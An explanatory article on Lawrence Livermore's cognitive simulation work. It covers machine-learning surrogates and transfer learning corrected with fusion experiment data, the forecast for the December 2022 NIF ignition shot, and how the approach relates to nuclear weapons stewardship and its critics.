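# Cognitive simulation at Lawrence Livermore: machine learning in nuclear weapons and fusion physics

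## What cognitive simulation is and how it serves the weapons program

Cognitive simulation, or CogSim, predicts the results of experiments by combining computer simulation, machine learning and laboratory data in one model. The name comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. Researchers there train a neural network on the output of large physics codes, then correct it with measurements from experiments. They have also used the method in biology and manufacturing, but nearly all the published evidence for it comes from laser fusion. Its developers stressed the needs of the nuclear weapons program most.

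### Weapons design without nuclear tests

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and has since had to maintain and assess its warheads by other means, a task called stockpile stewardship. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, runs that work. Its Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) program pays for the weapons codes and the supercomputers that run them. The National Academies describe modeling and simulation as "front and center" in stewardship since testing ended.

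Livermore assesses three warheads in the active stockpile and leads the design of the nuclear explosive package in three modernization programs, according to LLNL's fact sheet collection *Innovative Solutions for Complex Problems* (2026). Its weapons experts base their judgements on data from the old nuclear tests, on simulations and on modern experiments.

The codes approximate the physics and can't include physics that nobody yet knows. "We make approximations in these models. They have shortcomings," the Livermore physicist Brian Spears said in *Cognitive Simulation Supercharges Scientific Research* (2022), an article in the laboratory's magazine, S&TR. Experiments could expose the errors, but full-scale ones are few and expensive, and the amount of underground test data is fixed.

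Researchers can practise on inertial confinement fusion (ICF), in which they crush a small capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), up to 192 laser beams enter a small hollow cylinder, called a hohlraum, and strike its inner walls. The walls turn the laser light into X-rays, which heat a capsule two millimeters across. The capsule's shell explodes and squeezes the fuel inside, which is made of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Instruments record the resulting neutrons, temperature and X-ray images. The laboratory's designers simulate these implosions with HYDRA, a code that handles many kinds of physics at once. Its weapons scientists value the experiments because they produce some of the extreme conditions of a nuclear explosion.

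*Potential Ideas for an El Capitan Center of Excellence* (Spears, Van Essen and colleagues, 2018) explains how fusion research should help the weapons program. Weapons work needs large-scale computing to estimate uncertainty. Fusion researchers develop machine learning for the same purpose, and they can check their predictions against new shots at NIF. Weapons designers can then use the techniques "with increased confidence". The argument depends on this last step, which is an inference. A correct prediction about a fusion capsule is evidence for the method, but much weaker evidence for any particular prediction about a warhead, for which there can be no new full-scale test to correct the model.

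### The CogSim loop

The work begins with an ensemble, a large set of simulations with varied inputs. For a NIF experiment, the inputs include the capsule's thickness, the hohlraum's shape, the size of the laser entrance holes, the fuel mix, and the energy and timing of the laser pulse. For each combination, the code computes what the instruments would measure. A typical machine-learned model needs tens of thousands to millions of such examples.

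Researchers next train a surrogate, a neural network that takes the same inputs as the code and returns nearly the same outputs. A surrogate can be up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation "with only limited degradation in accuracy", according to the ASC program's plan for AI, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023). This step adds only speed, so even a perfect surrogate would reproduce any errors in the code's physics.

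Researchers correct the network by retraining part of it on measurements from experimental shots, a technique known as transfer learning. There are far too few shots to train a network from scratch, so it first learns the general relation between design and outcome from simulations that span the whole range of designs. Retraining then shifts its predictions toward the measured results for the few designs that have been fired, and the correction for any other design is an extrapolation.

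With the corrected model, designers can screen many candidate designs using little computing time, see how uncertain each prediction is, and choose one for detailed simulation or for a shot. The team then adds the result to the experimental data, retrains the network, and repeats the process.

Physicists had used a slower version of this loop for decades, comparing a simulation with an experiment, adjusting the model and designing the next shot. Spears says the old process worked well for 50 years, but he objects to how much data it wasted. In the project report, *Learning-Based Predictive Models*, he explains that earlier techniques could compare only a handful of measured quantities, whereas the new networks handle hundreds or thousands, including complete images. This could also help weapons researchers get more out of historical data that they cannot collect again.

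### From research project to Genesis Mission

By March 2018 the ASC program at Livermore had set up a Cognitive Computing Initiative. Its scope went beyond the loop, as Spears and colleagues also wanted to use machine learning inside the weapons program's codes. For instance, a network could replace a slow calculation of how hot matter absorbs and emits radiation, or predict when the grid under a simulation is about to tangle and relax it in time. The work was at an early stage. In one trial on a simple model of how materials deform, the learned version differed from the exact answer by 2–3%, and Spears and colleagues wrote that harder cases would need significant research.

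The fusion loop was developed under separate funding. Spears led it as a project of Livermore's laboratory-directed research program, which funds research that the laboratory chooses itself. His team produced an open data set of 100 million simulations and almost 5 billion images, built software to manage ensembles of that size, and trained a network on the Sierra supercomputer. Fusion was the testbed, but Spears gives as the reason for the work a "longstanding need" of the Energy Department's missions, "especially NNSA's stockpile stewardship mission".

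Spears later led a Director's Initiative in cognitive simulation. The other senior figure was Jim Brase, a deputy associate director for computing whose field was biology. He led Livermore's part in a drug-discovery consortium with GSK and others, and the laboratory's use of supercomputers for life science and biosecurity. In December 2021 both men joined the leadership of the new AI Innovation Incubator (AI3), with Spears as director. In *LLNL establishes AI Innovation Incubator to advance artificial intelligence for applied science*, Hall (2021) reported agreements with Google, IBM and NVIDIA, and an existing project with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and AMD to run CogSim on the future El Capitan supercomputer. The founders based the incubator on the CogSim approach and expected to use its results in the laboratory's national security work.

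Much of that leadership has moved into a larger enterprise, the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's data, supercomputers and laboratories in one AI platform. Spears is its technical director. *A National Security AI Platform* (Bremer, 2026) lists his Livermore colleagues Jeff Hittinger as operations officer and Cameron Cornell as executive officer. Peer-Timo Bremer now directs AI3. Charles Ball became the NNSA's lead for Genesis in January 2026, according to *Charles Ball appointed head of AI, Genesis Mission at NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

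LLNL now uses the CogSim name somewhat less. Its fact sheet on computing still lists "cognitive simulation" among both its achievements and its future aims, but the companion sheet on AI describes the same mix of surrogates, simulations and shot data without the label. Work on the loop continues. Bremer describes a platform in which teams of AI agents propose designs, simulate them, prepare experiments, learn from the results and plan the next cycle, with closed-loop autonomy as the goal for fiscal year 2027. One of the platform's "lighthouse" problems is the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile.

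### What the weapons program wants, and on what terms

The NNSA published its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* in March 2024, though the document is dated 2023. Spears and others from the agency and its three weapons laboratories wrote it. The strategy calls for machine learning at every stage of a warhead's life.

Ahrens and colleagues hope to discover materials with properties chosen in advance, such as high explosives that are safer to handle. For design, they want surrogates fast enough for designers to explore options interactively, including some that are impractical to simulate today. In manufacturing, they want to screen parts for defects automatically, because the parts are unusual and made in small numbers, and a single failure can be catastrophic. For warheads already in service, they propose comparing inspection data with a "digital twin", a simulated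 copy of the component, to find faults and their causes. They also planned to tune a large AI model on classified data in fiscal year 2024, as an assistant that could teach new weapons designers what their predecessors had done.

According to the strategy, commercial AI is inadequate as it stands because weapons data are sparse, errors have grave consequences, and the NNSA must be able to judge whether an answer is credible and sometimes explain how a model reached it. The strategy proposes combining the program's existing checks on its codes with newer work on bias and explainability. Until researchers have settled those questions, it restricts AI in high-consequence decisions to "validated solutions" or to a workflow with a human in the loop.

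That "or" leaves room for interpretation, because the paper gives no error limit or test that a surrogate must pass to count as validated, and it does not specify what the human in the loop has to check. Validation is also difficult because the same scarce measurements are needed to train a model and to test it. Lori Diachin, Livermore's principal deputy for computing, acknowledges the general problem in *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*, an LLNL article about the laboratory's podcast: "You can't necessarily trust what's coming out of an AI model." She adds that a human has to be ultimately responsible.

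### What is public about use on weapons

Official statements about actual use are broad and not very consistent. *Scientific discovery for stockpile stewardship* (Chen, September 2022) counted cognitive simulation among the discoveries that "have helped ensure the reliability" of the stockpile. In the magazine feature of the same season, Spears said the laboratory was already applying CogSim to stewardship, but the passage on particular stockpile uses is all in the future tense. In October 2025, a nominee for a post at the NNSA went further, telling senators in writing that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernize every current warhead (The Washington Times, 2025). By February 2026, LLNL was writing that it had "built AI models to assess the reliability of the nation's nuclear stockpile".

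Brad Wallin, who manages Livermore's weapons program, sounds more modest about AI. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, he credited El Capitan, in classified use since 2025, with much faster three-dimensional design work, but said exploring AI on the machine is "something we're just jumping into now". These accounts may all be true if "AI" covers anything from a defect detector to a surrogate for a full weapons code. Wallin's is probably the best guide to design work, since he runs the program and had no obvious reason to understate the effort.

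Few examples are tied to a named weapon. A 2025 ASC newsletter describes one, a model of the W93/Mk7, a planned warhead and its reentry body. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, not Livermore, updated the model with machine-learning tools and new numerical techniques, and the simulations ran 35 times faster on a new computer. That figure does not separate the effect of machine learning from the effects of the new numerical techniques and the new computer. The model simulated how the structure moves and vibrates, not a nuclear explosion. Livermore is using AI to optimize the payload of Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle it is developing with three other NNSA sites.

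None of these accounts identifies a warhead decision that was based on a CogSim model or gives such a model's error on weapons data. They also don't report whether a corrected surrogate has ever contributed to the annual stockpile assessment or to the certification of a warhead. Much of this information is probably missing because it is classified, and its absence is not evidence that the work failed. But outsiders have to judge the method by its record in fusion.

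### The watchdog's objection

Tri-Valley CAREs, a citizens' group that monitors the laboratory, objects to this arrangement. It argues that AI could speed up weapons work while public oversight stays slow and limited, and that classified data and proprietary software will hide more of the reasoning from reviewers. It also fears that a confidently worded but mistaken AI summary could weaken safety controls in buildings that hold explosives or radioactive material. The group is not satisfied with promises of human oversight. It wants written rules on when staff may not use AI, independent validation, a record of uncertainty, and accountability when a recommendation turns out wrong, all of which the NNSA's strategy leaves vague.

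To support its case, the group says that roughly 89% of Livermore's requested funding for fiscal year 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. The figure is right, but it counts only money from the Energy Department, whose *Laboratory Table* (2026) lists $2.836 billion for weapons activities out of $3.203 billion, or 88.6%. Across all sponsors, including the military and other outside customers, weapons made up $2.384 billion of a $3.706 billion portfolio in fiscal year 2025, or 64%, according to LLNL's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026). The weapons share of Energy Department money alone was 85% that year.

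The 89% figure does not establish Tri-Valley CAREs' conclusion that most of the laboratory's AI work must relate to weapons, because the budget table has no line for AI and the laboratory could divide its AI effort quite differently. The group could make a better argument about CogSim from the same table, which lists inertial confinement fusion ($579 million) and ASC ($233 million) under weapons activities. Even the published fusion research therefore belongs to a field that the government funds as weapons work.

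The laboratory hardly disputes this. LLNL says its core responsibility is designing nuclear weapons and keeping the stockpile safe, secure and effective, and it describes its work on antibodies, cancer and materials as other uses of the same skills. Its weapons mission also goes beyond upkeep. It regards the 10 to 15 years needed to field a life-extended warhead as a danger in itself while two nuclear adversaries are modernizing quickly, and it wants computing that can help certify "all-new strategic weapon systems" without a nuclear test. Livermore says the benefit of these tools is faster design, which is largely why Tri-Valley CAREs objects to them.

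## Correcting simulations with experimental data

Physicists corrected simulations with experimental data before they turned to neural networks. The usual statistical approach, called calibration, treats a measured result as the sum of the simulation's prediction, a discrepancy and random measurement error. Researchers estimate the discrepancy from past experiments, but they often have to choose its mathematical form in advance, and with few experiments the form has to be simple. *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments* (Humbird, Peterson and McClarren, 2018) proposed retraining part of a neural network instead, which avoids having to choose a form for the discrepancy. Kelli Humbird, a design physicist at Livermore, and her colleagues then adapted the idea to NIF, which required considerable changes.

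### How the retraining works

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples.

In transfer learning, researchers train a network on simulations, freeze the weights in its early layers, and then retrain the last layers (the final two in the 2018 paper) on measurements from real shots. The frozen layers keep what the network learned from the simulations.

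The technique comes from image recognition. The early layers of an image network detect edges and simple shapes, which are common to all pictures, and the later layers detect details such as eyes or ears. To recognize a new kind of object, researchers can therefore keep the early layers and retrain the rest on a small set of pictures. NIF staff used this method to classify damage to the laser's optics with over 98% accuracy, although they had too few labeled images to train a network from scratch. For fusion, Humbird and colleagues reasoned that changing the last layers would alter the predictions in fairly simple ways, whereas changing the early ones could distort the whole relation between design and outcome. They treated which layers to retrain as a design choice, and other layers may suit other problems better.

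A network retrained too freely on a few shots will memorize them and lose what it learned from the simulations, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. In the journal version of the paper, which has the same title, Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2019) say they guard against this by retraining few weights, in small steps, for a limited number of passes through the data.

### A toy problem

Humbird and colleagues first tried the method on a function simple enough to check by hand. They used f(a, x) = x·e^(ax), with x between −1 and 1 and a between 0 and 1, to represent reality. A crude "simulation" was x, and a better one was x + ax². At x = 1 and a = 1, the true value is 2.72, the better simulation gives 2 and the crude one gives 1.

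The researchers scored each network by explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the variance of the errors to the variance of the true values, so a perfect network scores 1.

| Training data | Explained variance (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 100 experiments | 0.994 ± 0.004 |
| 100 better simulations, then 25 experiments | 0.994 ± 0.006 |
| 100 crude simulations, then 25 experiments | 0.954 ± 0.041 |
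| 100 crude simulations, then 50 better ones, then 25 experiments | 0.981 ± 0.025 |

A network trained first on good simulations needed only 25 experiments to match the result from 100. A network that started from crude simulations did significantly worse than that. Humbird and colleagues then added a middle step, retraining the network from crude simulations on the better ones before using the experiments. With this procedure, which they named hierarchical transfer learning, the network's score was no longer significantly different from the best. In further trials, about 30 of the better simulations were enough for the middle step.

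The case for the middle step is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested each network only against the one trained on 100 experiments. The hierarchical route scored 0.027 higher than the direct route from crude simulations, and both scores varied by about that much from run to run. The comparison also leaves out a network trained on 25 experiments alone, so it can't show how much the simulations contributed.

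### The Omega study

The experimental data came from Omega, a laser at the University of Rochester that shines directly on the capsule, with no hohlraum. The researchers had 23 shots, each described by nine inputs. Seven set the shape and energy of the laser pulse, and the other two were the capsule's outer radius and the thickness of its layer of frozen fuel.

They also had 30,000 simulations from LILAC, a code that in this case treated the capsule as a perfect sphere. Each took about ten minutes on one processor and left out, among other things, the energy that passes between crossing laser beams. For each of the 23 shots, they had a more detailed LILAC run that included this effect and better models of the materials and heat flow, and took about ten hours.

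The 30,000 lower-quality simulations took about 5,000 hours of computing, and the 23 higher-quality ones took another 230. Running all 30,000 at the higher quality would have taken 300,000 hours. If the method can learn from a few examples how the two kinds of simulation differ, it saves more than 98% of that time.

Humbird and colleagues trained five networks on different random samples of the cheap simulations and used the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. They then retrained the last two layers of each on 20 shots and tested it on the other three. Instruments had recorded five relevant quantities for every shot:

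- the neutron yield
- the ion temperature, which is the temperature of the fuel's nuclei
- the areal density, or density times thickness, which shows how well the laser compressed the fuel
- the bang time, when fusion peaks
- the burn width, which is how long fusion lasts

Twenty shots supply only 100 such measurements, and the two layers contain several hundred weights, so the limits on retraining matter a great deal.

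The simulated yield was off by more than a factor of ten for most shots. Networks trained on simulations that took little compute, and then directly on experiments, still had explained variance scores of 0.84 to 0.96 on the test shots, depending on the quantity predicted.

The intermediate step of training on high-fidelity simulations raised the average score for four of the five quantities and lowered it for the yield, from 0.96 to 0.82, but none of these differences was statistically significant. According to Humbird and colleagues, the high-fidelity simulations were no closer to the experiments than the low-fidelity ones. With three test shots per network, the comparison could have detected only a large benefit. It does suggest, however, that better physics in a code does not guarantee better predictions, and the intermediate step is useful only if the predictions are better.

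Hierarchical transfer learning is easier when the aim is only to imitate a better simulation. *Automated simulation-based design via multi-fidelity active learning and optimisation* (2025) describes networks trained first on one-dimensional simulations of directly driven implosions and then, with all but the last two layers frozen, on a smaller set of two-dimensional ones. The work used no experimental data, so it gives no reason to revise the Omega result.

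To imitate forecasting, Humbird and colleagues also retrained their networks on the oldest 19 shots and predicted the newest four. The newest designs lay slightly outside the range of the earlier shots but inside the range of the simulations, and the predictions were accurate. The test was not completely blind, because the newest four shots could have influenced the training settings, which the researchers had chosen using random selections from all 23 shots. They acknowledged this in the journal version but thought it unlikely to have made much difference.

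The retrained network also led to a different design than the simulations did. Of the designs the researchers searched, the network predicted the highest product of yield and areal density squared for a thicker capsule, driven at lower power for longer. It predicted that the best design from the low-compute simulations would perform 24% worse. Nobody had tested either design experimentally, but Omega's researchers had used simpler statistical models to choose a thicker fuel layer, and had confirmed the gain with a series of shots. Ejaz (2021) reports that Omega's laboratory was building a network based on Humbird's approach.

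### Why this fails at NIF

In *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021) explain that they could not repeat the Omega method on ordinary NIF shots because it requires enough simulations to fill the space of possible designs, which becomes impractical beyond about ten inputs. NIF shots differ in many more ways than that. Researchers would struggle to find more than a dozen that fit into a ten-input space, so most of the facility's data would go unused.

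The hohlraum also makes correction harder, because Livermore's most detailed simulations cover only the capsule and start from the X-rays that reach it. Researchers calculate those X-rays with a separate hohlraum simulation, which is often wrong, and then adjust them until the capsule simulation reproduces some of the measurements. After this adjustment, the simulation and the experiment no longer share a set of inputs on which to retrain the network. Simulating the hohlraum every time would solve this, but it takes so much computing that such ensembles are limited to about five inputs.

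The difficulty is specific to hohlraum shots. NIF can also fire its beams straight at a capsule, a scheme called polar direct drive. In *Machine learning design and prediction of polar direct drive experiments*, Humbird, Peterson and colleagues applied transfer learning to those shots and updated the model during the campaign. Their conference abstract gives no error figures.

### Correcting results instead of designs

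NIF shots with very different designs often produce similar results, since most are designed for high performance. Humbird and colleagues therefore left the design out of the network's inputs and trained it to predict measured results from simulated ones.

They used an autoencoder, a network in which an encoder compresses a set of numbers into a smaller set and a decoder expands these to recover the original. Here the encoder reduced seven quantities to five numbers. To recover the seven accurately, the network had to learn how they vary together, which it did from 160,000 two-dimensional HYDRA simulations of capsules.

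The researchers then simulated each real shot and put the seven simulated results into the encoder. They retrained the last two layers of the decoder to return the seven measured values instead of the simulated ones. For a new shot, a designer runs an ordinary simulation and passes its results through the retrained network. The design can have any number of inputs, because the network uses only the simulation's results.

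The data came from 47 shots fired in several campaigns over three years. Humbird and colleagues reserved the newest seven shots for testing. They added the other 40 one at a time, in order of date, and retrained the original network after each addition. The errors fell unevenly at first and leveled off after 15 to 20 shots. After 20 shots had been added, the average errors on the seven test shots were as follows.

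| Quantity | Simulation alone | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Bang time | 9% | 4% |
| Burn width | 50% | 14% |
| Deuterium–tritium neutron yield (logarithm) | 73% | 3% |
| Deuterium–tritium ion temperature | 200% | 7% |
| Deuterium–deuterium neutron yield (logarithm) | 87% | 7% |
| Deuterium–deuterium ion temperature | 300% | 7% |
| Downscatter ratio (share of neutrons slowed by the dense fuel) | 14% | 8% |

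These figures average about 105% before retraining and 7% after it. Humbird and colleagues quote averages of 110% and "less than 7%", presumably from a slightly different calculation. Kawamoto (2021), in the LLNL article *New machine-learning tactic sharpens NIF shot predictions*, wrote that the errors had been "as high as 110 percent", but 110% was the average error and the highest was 300%.

### How much of the improvement is real

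The error before retraining is a poor guide to how well NIF's designers could already predict shots. To save computing time, Humbird and colleagues used a one-dimensional hohlraum model and left it untuned. Designers normally adjust their simulations to match similar earlier shots, and they would probably not have been wrong about a temperature by a factor of three or four. The researchers acknowledge that two-dimensional hohlraum simulations are more realistic, and they expected better results from starting with those.

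The errors after retraining are small, but the test included only seven shots, from campaigns whose results tend to be similar. Simply predicting the average of the earlier shots, without using the simulations, might also have worked fairly well, at least for temperature. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

The yield errors, 73% before correction and 3% after, are errors in the logarithm of the yield. A shot that makes 10^16 neutrons has a base-10 logarithm of 16, so a 3% error would be about 0.5, or a factor of three in the yield. By the same calculation, the 73% error would be nearly twelve powers of ten. That is hardly credible, so the researchers probably rescaled the logarithms first. Either way, the 3% is not an error in fusion energy, which decides whether a shot ignites.

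Leaving out the design also means that two different designs with the same seven simulated results receive the same correction, even if the simulation is wrong about them for different reasons. In *Suppressing simulation bias in multi-modal data using transfer learning*, Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence that this matters. They kept the design inputs, but to do so they had to limit themselves to ten shots from one NIF campaign, Bigfoot, with nine inputs and 92,000 HYDRA simulations. They also had to infer some of the inputs statistically, which adds uncertainty to the predictions.

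Kustowski and colleagues retrained their network on seven shots and tested it on the other three, repeating this 500 times with different random splits. Predictions improved for eight of the ten measured quantities. They then tried a linear conversion from simulated to measured results that used no design inputs. For eight of the ten quantities, its predictions were worse than the uncorrected simulation's. Humbird's autoencoder is nonlinear and had more shots to learn from, so it may not fail in the same way. But the comparison suggests that the relation between design and outcome is worth keeping when shots are scarce.

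After the Omega study, Humbird and her co-authors wrote that the networks might be inaccurate far from the experimental data, and they recommended small steps, with retraining after each new shot. The NIF study does not support taking larger steps, since all its shots came before the first ignition and the correction had no examples of an igniting capsule to learn from. In *Data-driven models for improved preshot predictions of ICF experiments at the NIF*, Humbird later reported using the model on recent shots "with progressively increasing accuracy", but the abstract gives no figures.

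### A campaign without real shots

Humbird and Peterson (2022), in *Transfer learning driven design optimization for inertial confinement fusion*, asked whether a retrained network could guide a series of shots toward a higher yield. They fired no real shots. Their "experiments" were calculations with a distorted version of a HYDRA surrogate:

Y = A · HYDRA(Bx) + ε

Here Y is the neutron yield and x is a list of four laser pulse settings. A and B are random matrices that distort the surrogate's output and inputs, and ε is noise of about 5%. Humbird and Peterson could repeat the campaign dozens of times, drawing new matrices each time to create a different invented reality.

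The researchers first trained the network on 2,000 two-dimensional hohlraum simulations based on a 2017 NIF shot. After each imaginary shot, they retrained its last layer and chose the next design by Bayesian optimization, which accounts for both the predicted yield and its uncertainty. They kept each new design fairly close to the best one so far because they didn't consider either transfer learning or the rival method reliable for extrapolation.

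The trials compared transfer learning with a version of designers' usual method, which is to multiply the simulated laser drive by correction factors until the simulation matches earlier shots. In one set of trials, B only rescaled each setting separately, an error that such factors can in principle correct. The correction factors did better for roughly the first six shots, but by 20 shots transfer learning had reached about 90% of the highest possible yield and the correction factors about 80%. When B also mixed the settings together, the correction factors leveled off at about 70%, while transfer learning again reached 90%. A network trained only on the imaginary shots, without simulations, leveled off at about 85%.

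This comparison is fairer than the one in the NIF study because the rival method is one that designers use. Real experiments are likely to be harder, however. The invented realities were distortions of the same surrogate from which the network had learned, so they contained no physics that HYDRA lacks, and a real design has far more than four settings. Pretraining on 2,000 computationally demanding simulations gained about five percentage points of yield over the network that used none.

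### Later tests on real data

In *Transformer-Powered Surrogates Close the ICF Simulation-Experiment Gap with Extremely Limited Data*, Olson, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to the same ten Bigfoot shots. When they held out one shot at a time, the transformer's average squared error over the ten quantities was 0.49, compared with 0.87 for Kustowski's method. When they retrained on only seven shots, the transformer's error was 0.63, and they measured an error of 73 for Kustowski's method. Kustowski and colleagues had seen no wild predictions in their own 500 trials, so with this little data the outcome probably depends heavily on the training settings. Olson and colleagues warn that a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can easily overfit 10 or 20 experiments. More shots would help, but each costs about $1 million.

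Pretraining on simulations stops helping once there is enough real data. *Transfer Learning for Analysis of Collective and Non-Collective Thomson Scattering Spectra* (2025) examines networks that work out a plasma's density and temperature from the laser light it scatters. Pretraining on synthetic data improved accuracy when there were fewer than about 200 experimental samples. With many more, networks trained on experiments alone did better. The threshold for fusion shots could be quite different, but in 2021 Humbird and colleagues counted only about 100 NIF shots that they could have used.

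*Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) presents a model for designing laser pulses. Its developers retrained the model on 70% of a set of 300 experimental pulses, and its surrogate's predictions for the remaining 30% were off by 8%. This is a much bigger test than seven shots, but it also used past data, and the developers left predictions of new shots to future work.

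*Decomposition-Guided Diffusion Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion Prediction* (2026) introduces a public benchmark of 50,000 simulations and 232 experimental shots. It also criticizes most earlier models for returning a single value for each design. Small imperfections can greatly change a fusion shot's yield, so two shots of the same design may give very different results, which a single value can't represent.

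## Forecasting the December 2022 ignition shot

NIF's researchers ran into this problem on August 8, 2021, when they fired a shot that released 1.35 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy, about eight times as much as their best shots earlier that year. The fuel heated itself faster than it lost energy, which counts as ignition under the Lawson criterion. But the laser delivered 1.9 MJ, so the target gain was only 0.7, and the National Academy of Sciences' 1997 definition of ignition requires a gain above 1.

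The researchers then fired five more shots of nearly the same design, but these yielded only 30–50% as much energy as the August shot, according to *Design of the first fusion experiment to achieve target energy gain* (Kritcher, Zylstra and colleagues, 2024). Defects in some capsules had mixed capsule material into the fuel and cooled it, and uneven laser light or capsule walls had made some implosions lopsided. Near the ignition threshold, slightly cooler fuel produces far less fusion, so small flaws greatly reduced the yield.

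Livermore's CogSim team used these shots as a sample of what can go wrong at NIF to estimate how a new design would perform with the same flaws. In late November 2022, the team estimated about a 50% chance that the next shot would ignite. On December 5, the laser delivered 2.05 MJ and the target released 3.15 MJ, a gain of 1.5.

### What the designers did

A separate team under the physicist Annie Kritcher designed the shot. The team had proposed a thicker capsule immediately after the August 2021 result, when engineers were already working to raise the laser's energy. To limit damage to the optics, the engineers kept the peak power at about 440 terawatts and lengthened the pulse.

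In HYDRA simulations, a longer pulse put only about 3 kilojoules more into the implosion of the old capsule, compared with about 20 for a capsule whose diamond shell was 6 micrometers (7%) thicker. The extra mass also holds the fuel together for longer, so more of it burns. But a heavier shell moves more slowly, and below a certain speed the fuel does not ignite. The designers used HYDRA to choose a thickness that left some margin for flaws.

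The designers first tested the design in September 2022 and got 1.2 MJ from an implosion that came out flattened. The longer pulse gave plasma from the hohlraum walls more time to obstruct the inner laser beams. The designers then changed the beams' wavelengths to transfer more energy from the outer beams to the inner ones. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb 2024), the collaboration's main paper on the shot, reports that they also matched HYDRA to the September result and calculated that a symmetric implosion would yield at least 2.5 times as much, which would be at least 3.0 MJ.

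The designers had therefore predicted ignition without CogSim. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reported that they used traditional methods for this shot and machine learning only for predictions. They passed the finished design to the CogSim team, whose job was to estimate how likely it was to work under realistic conditions.

### How the CogSim team made its forecast

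Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, a set of workshop slides, explain the method. The team began by training a surrogate on about 30,000 simulations of the August 2021 capsule. Each simulation had eight inputs:

- the timing of the shocks that compress the fuel
- the peak power of the X-ray drive
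- the length of the drive
- the amount of capsule material mixed into the fuel
- a push from one side, which makes the fuel drift
- flattening or stretching of the implosion at peak drive
- flattening or stretching at the end of the drive
- the strength of the most penetrating X-rays

Several of these are flaws that researchers can't easily measure. The surrogate predicted seven of their measurable consequences, including the neutron yield, the temperature, and the size and shape of the burning core.

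The next task was to work backward from the measurements of each shot to its hidden flaws. The team used Bayesian inference, which follows the rule

P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) · P(x)

Here x is a set of values for the eight inputs and y is the set of measured results. P(x), the prior, is how plausible those values seemed before the shot. P(y | x) is high if the surrogate's predictions for those values match the measurements within their errors. The product of the two gives the plausibility of the values after the shot.

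The team found the plausible combinations using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible inputs that spends most of its time where the match is good. The walk takes about a million evaluations, which is far too many for HYDRA but practical with a surrogate. It produces a range of possible explanations, because more than one combination of flaws can account for the same disappointing shot.

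The team then combined the results for individual shots into a variability model, a single probability distribution over the flaws of the whole design. The distribution has a mean for each input and a covariance, which describes how widely the inputs vary and which of them tend to vary together. This step is probably the weakest statistically. The diagram of the model in the slides shows four shots, the August one and three repeats. Seven measurements per shot give 28 numbers, fewer than the 44 in the means and full covariance of eight inputs. The researchers' prior assumptions must therefore matter a good deal, and *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* (Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, 2023) lists "expert priors" among the ingredients of the forecast.

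Because the team modeled the flaws, it could estimate what the same flaws would do to a thicker capsule. Fitting a bell curve to the measured yields would have been simpler, but it would have described the old design and given no forecast for a new one.

To make the forecast, the team needed a surrogate of the new design, and it might have only two weeks between receiving the design and the shot. That was too little time for another 30,000 simulations, so the team ran a few dozen, at inputs chosen by a mathematical rule called stochastic collocation, and used them to retrain the existing surrogate. This was transfer learning from one simulated design to another, and it used no experimental data. The team then passed the distribution of flaws through the new surrogate to get a distribution of yields. The share of that distribution above 2.05 MJ is the probability of ignition.

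The calculation assumes that the new shot will have the same kinds of flaws as the old ones, with the same frequency. But Abu-Shawareb and colleagues report that the December capsule contained more than 400 inclusions (tiny tungsten-rich specks in the diamond), compared with 15 in the August 2021 capsule, and had 70 surface pits, compared with 269. The researchers knew about the inclusions before the shot and suspected that they would hurt its performance, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025). The published descriptions of the forecast don't mention any adjustment for them.

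The CogSim team finished its analysis in late November and showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. The average expected yield was about 2.5 MJ. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, Spears recalled that the measured yield was toward the upper end of the range to which the model had given a 50% probability. The designers' estimate of at least 3.0 MJ was closer to the result but did not include a probability, which the CogSim team contributed. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues describe this as the first shot for which anyone had predicted a significant chance of break-even.

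### The published probabilities disagree

Livermore's researchers have published different probabilities for both designs. The latest figure for the December design is in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The paper by Abu-Shawareb and colleagues gives only the ratio between the old and new probabilities.

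| Source | December 2022 design | August 2021 design | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, article on the forecast | 50.2% | 17.3% | 2.9 |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 48% | 7% | 6.9 |
| Abu-Shawareb and colleagues, February 2024 | not given | not given | 14 |
| Spears and colleagues, August 2025 (abstract) | more than 70% | not given | not given |

The team's forecast before the shot was almost certainly the one near 50%. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, told a press conference eight days after the shot that the previous week's predictions had given a "better than 50% chance" of ignition. Imperial College London's abstract for the talk *Predicting fusion ignition* gives the figure as around 50% a week before the shot, and the annual report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) gives it as "slightly better than 50 percent".

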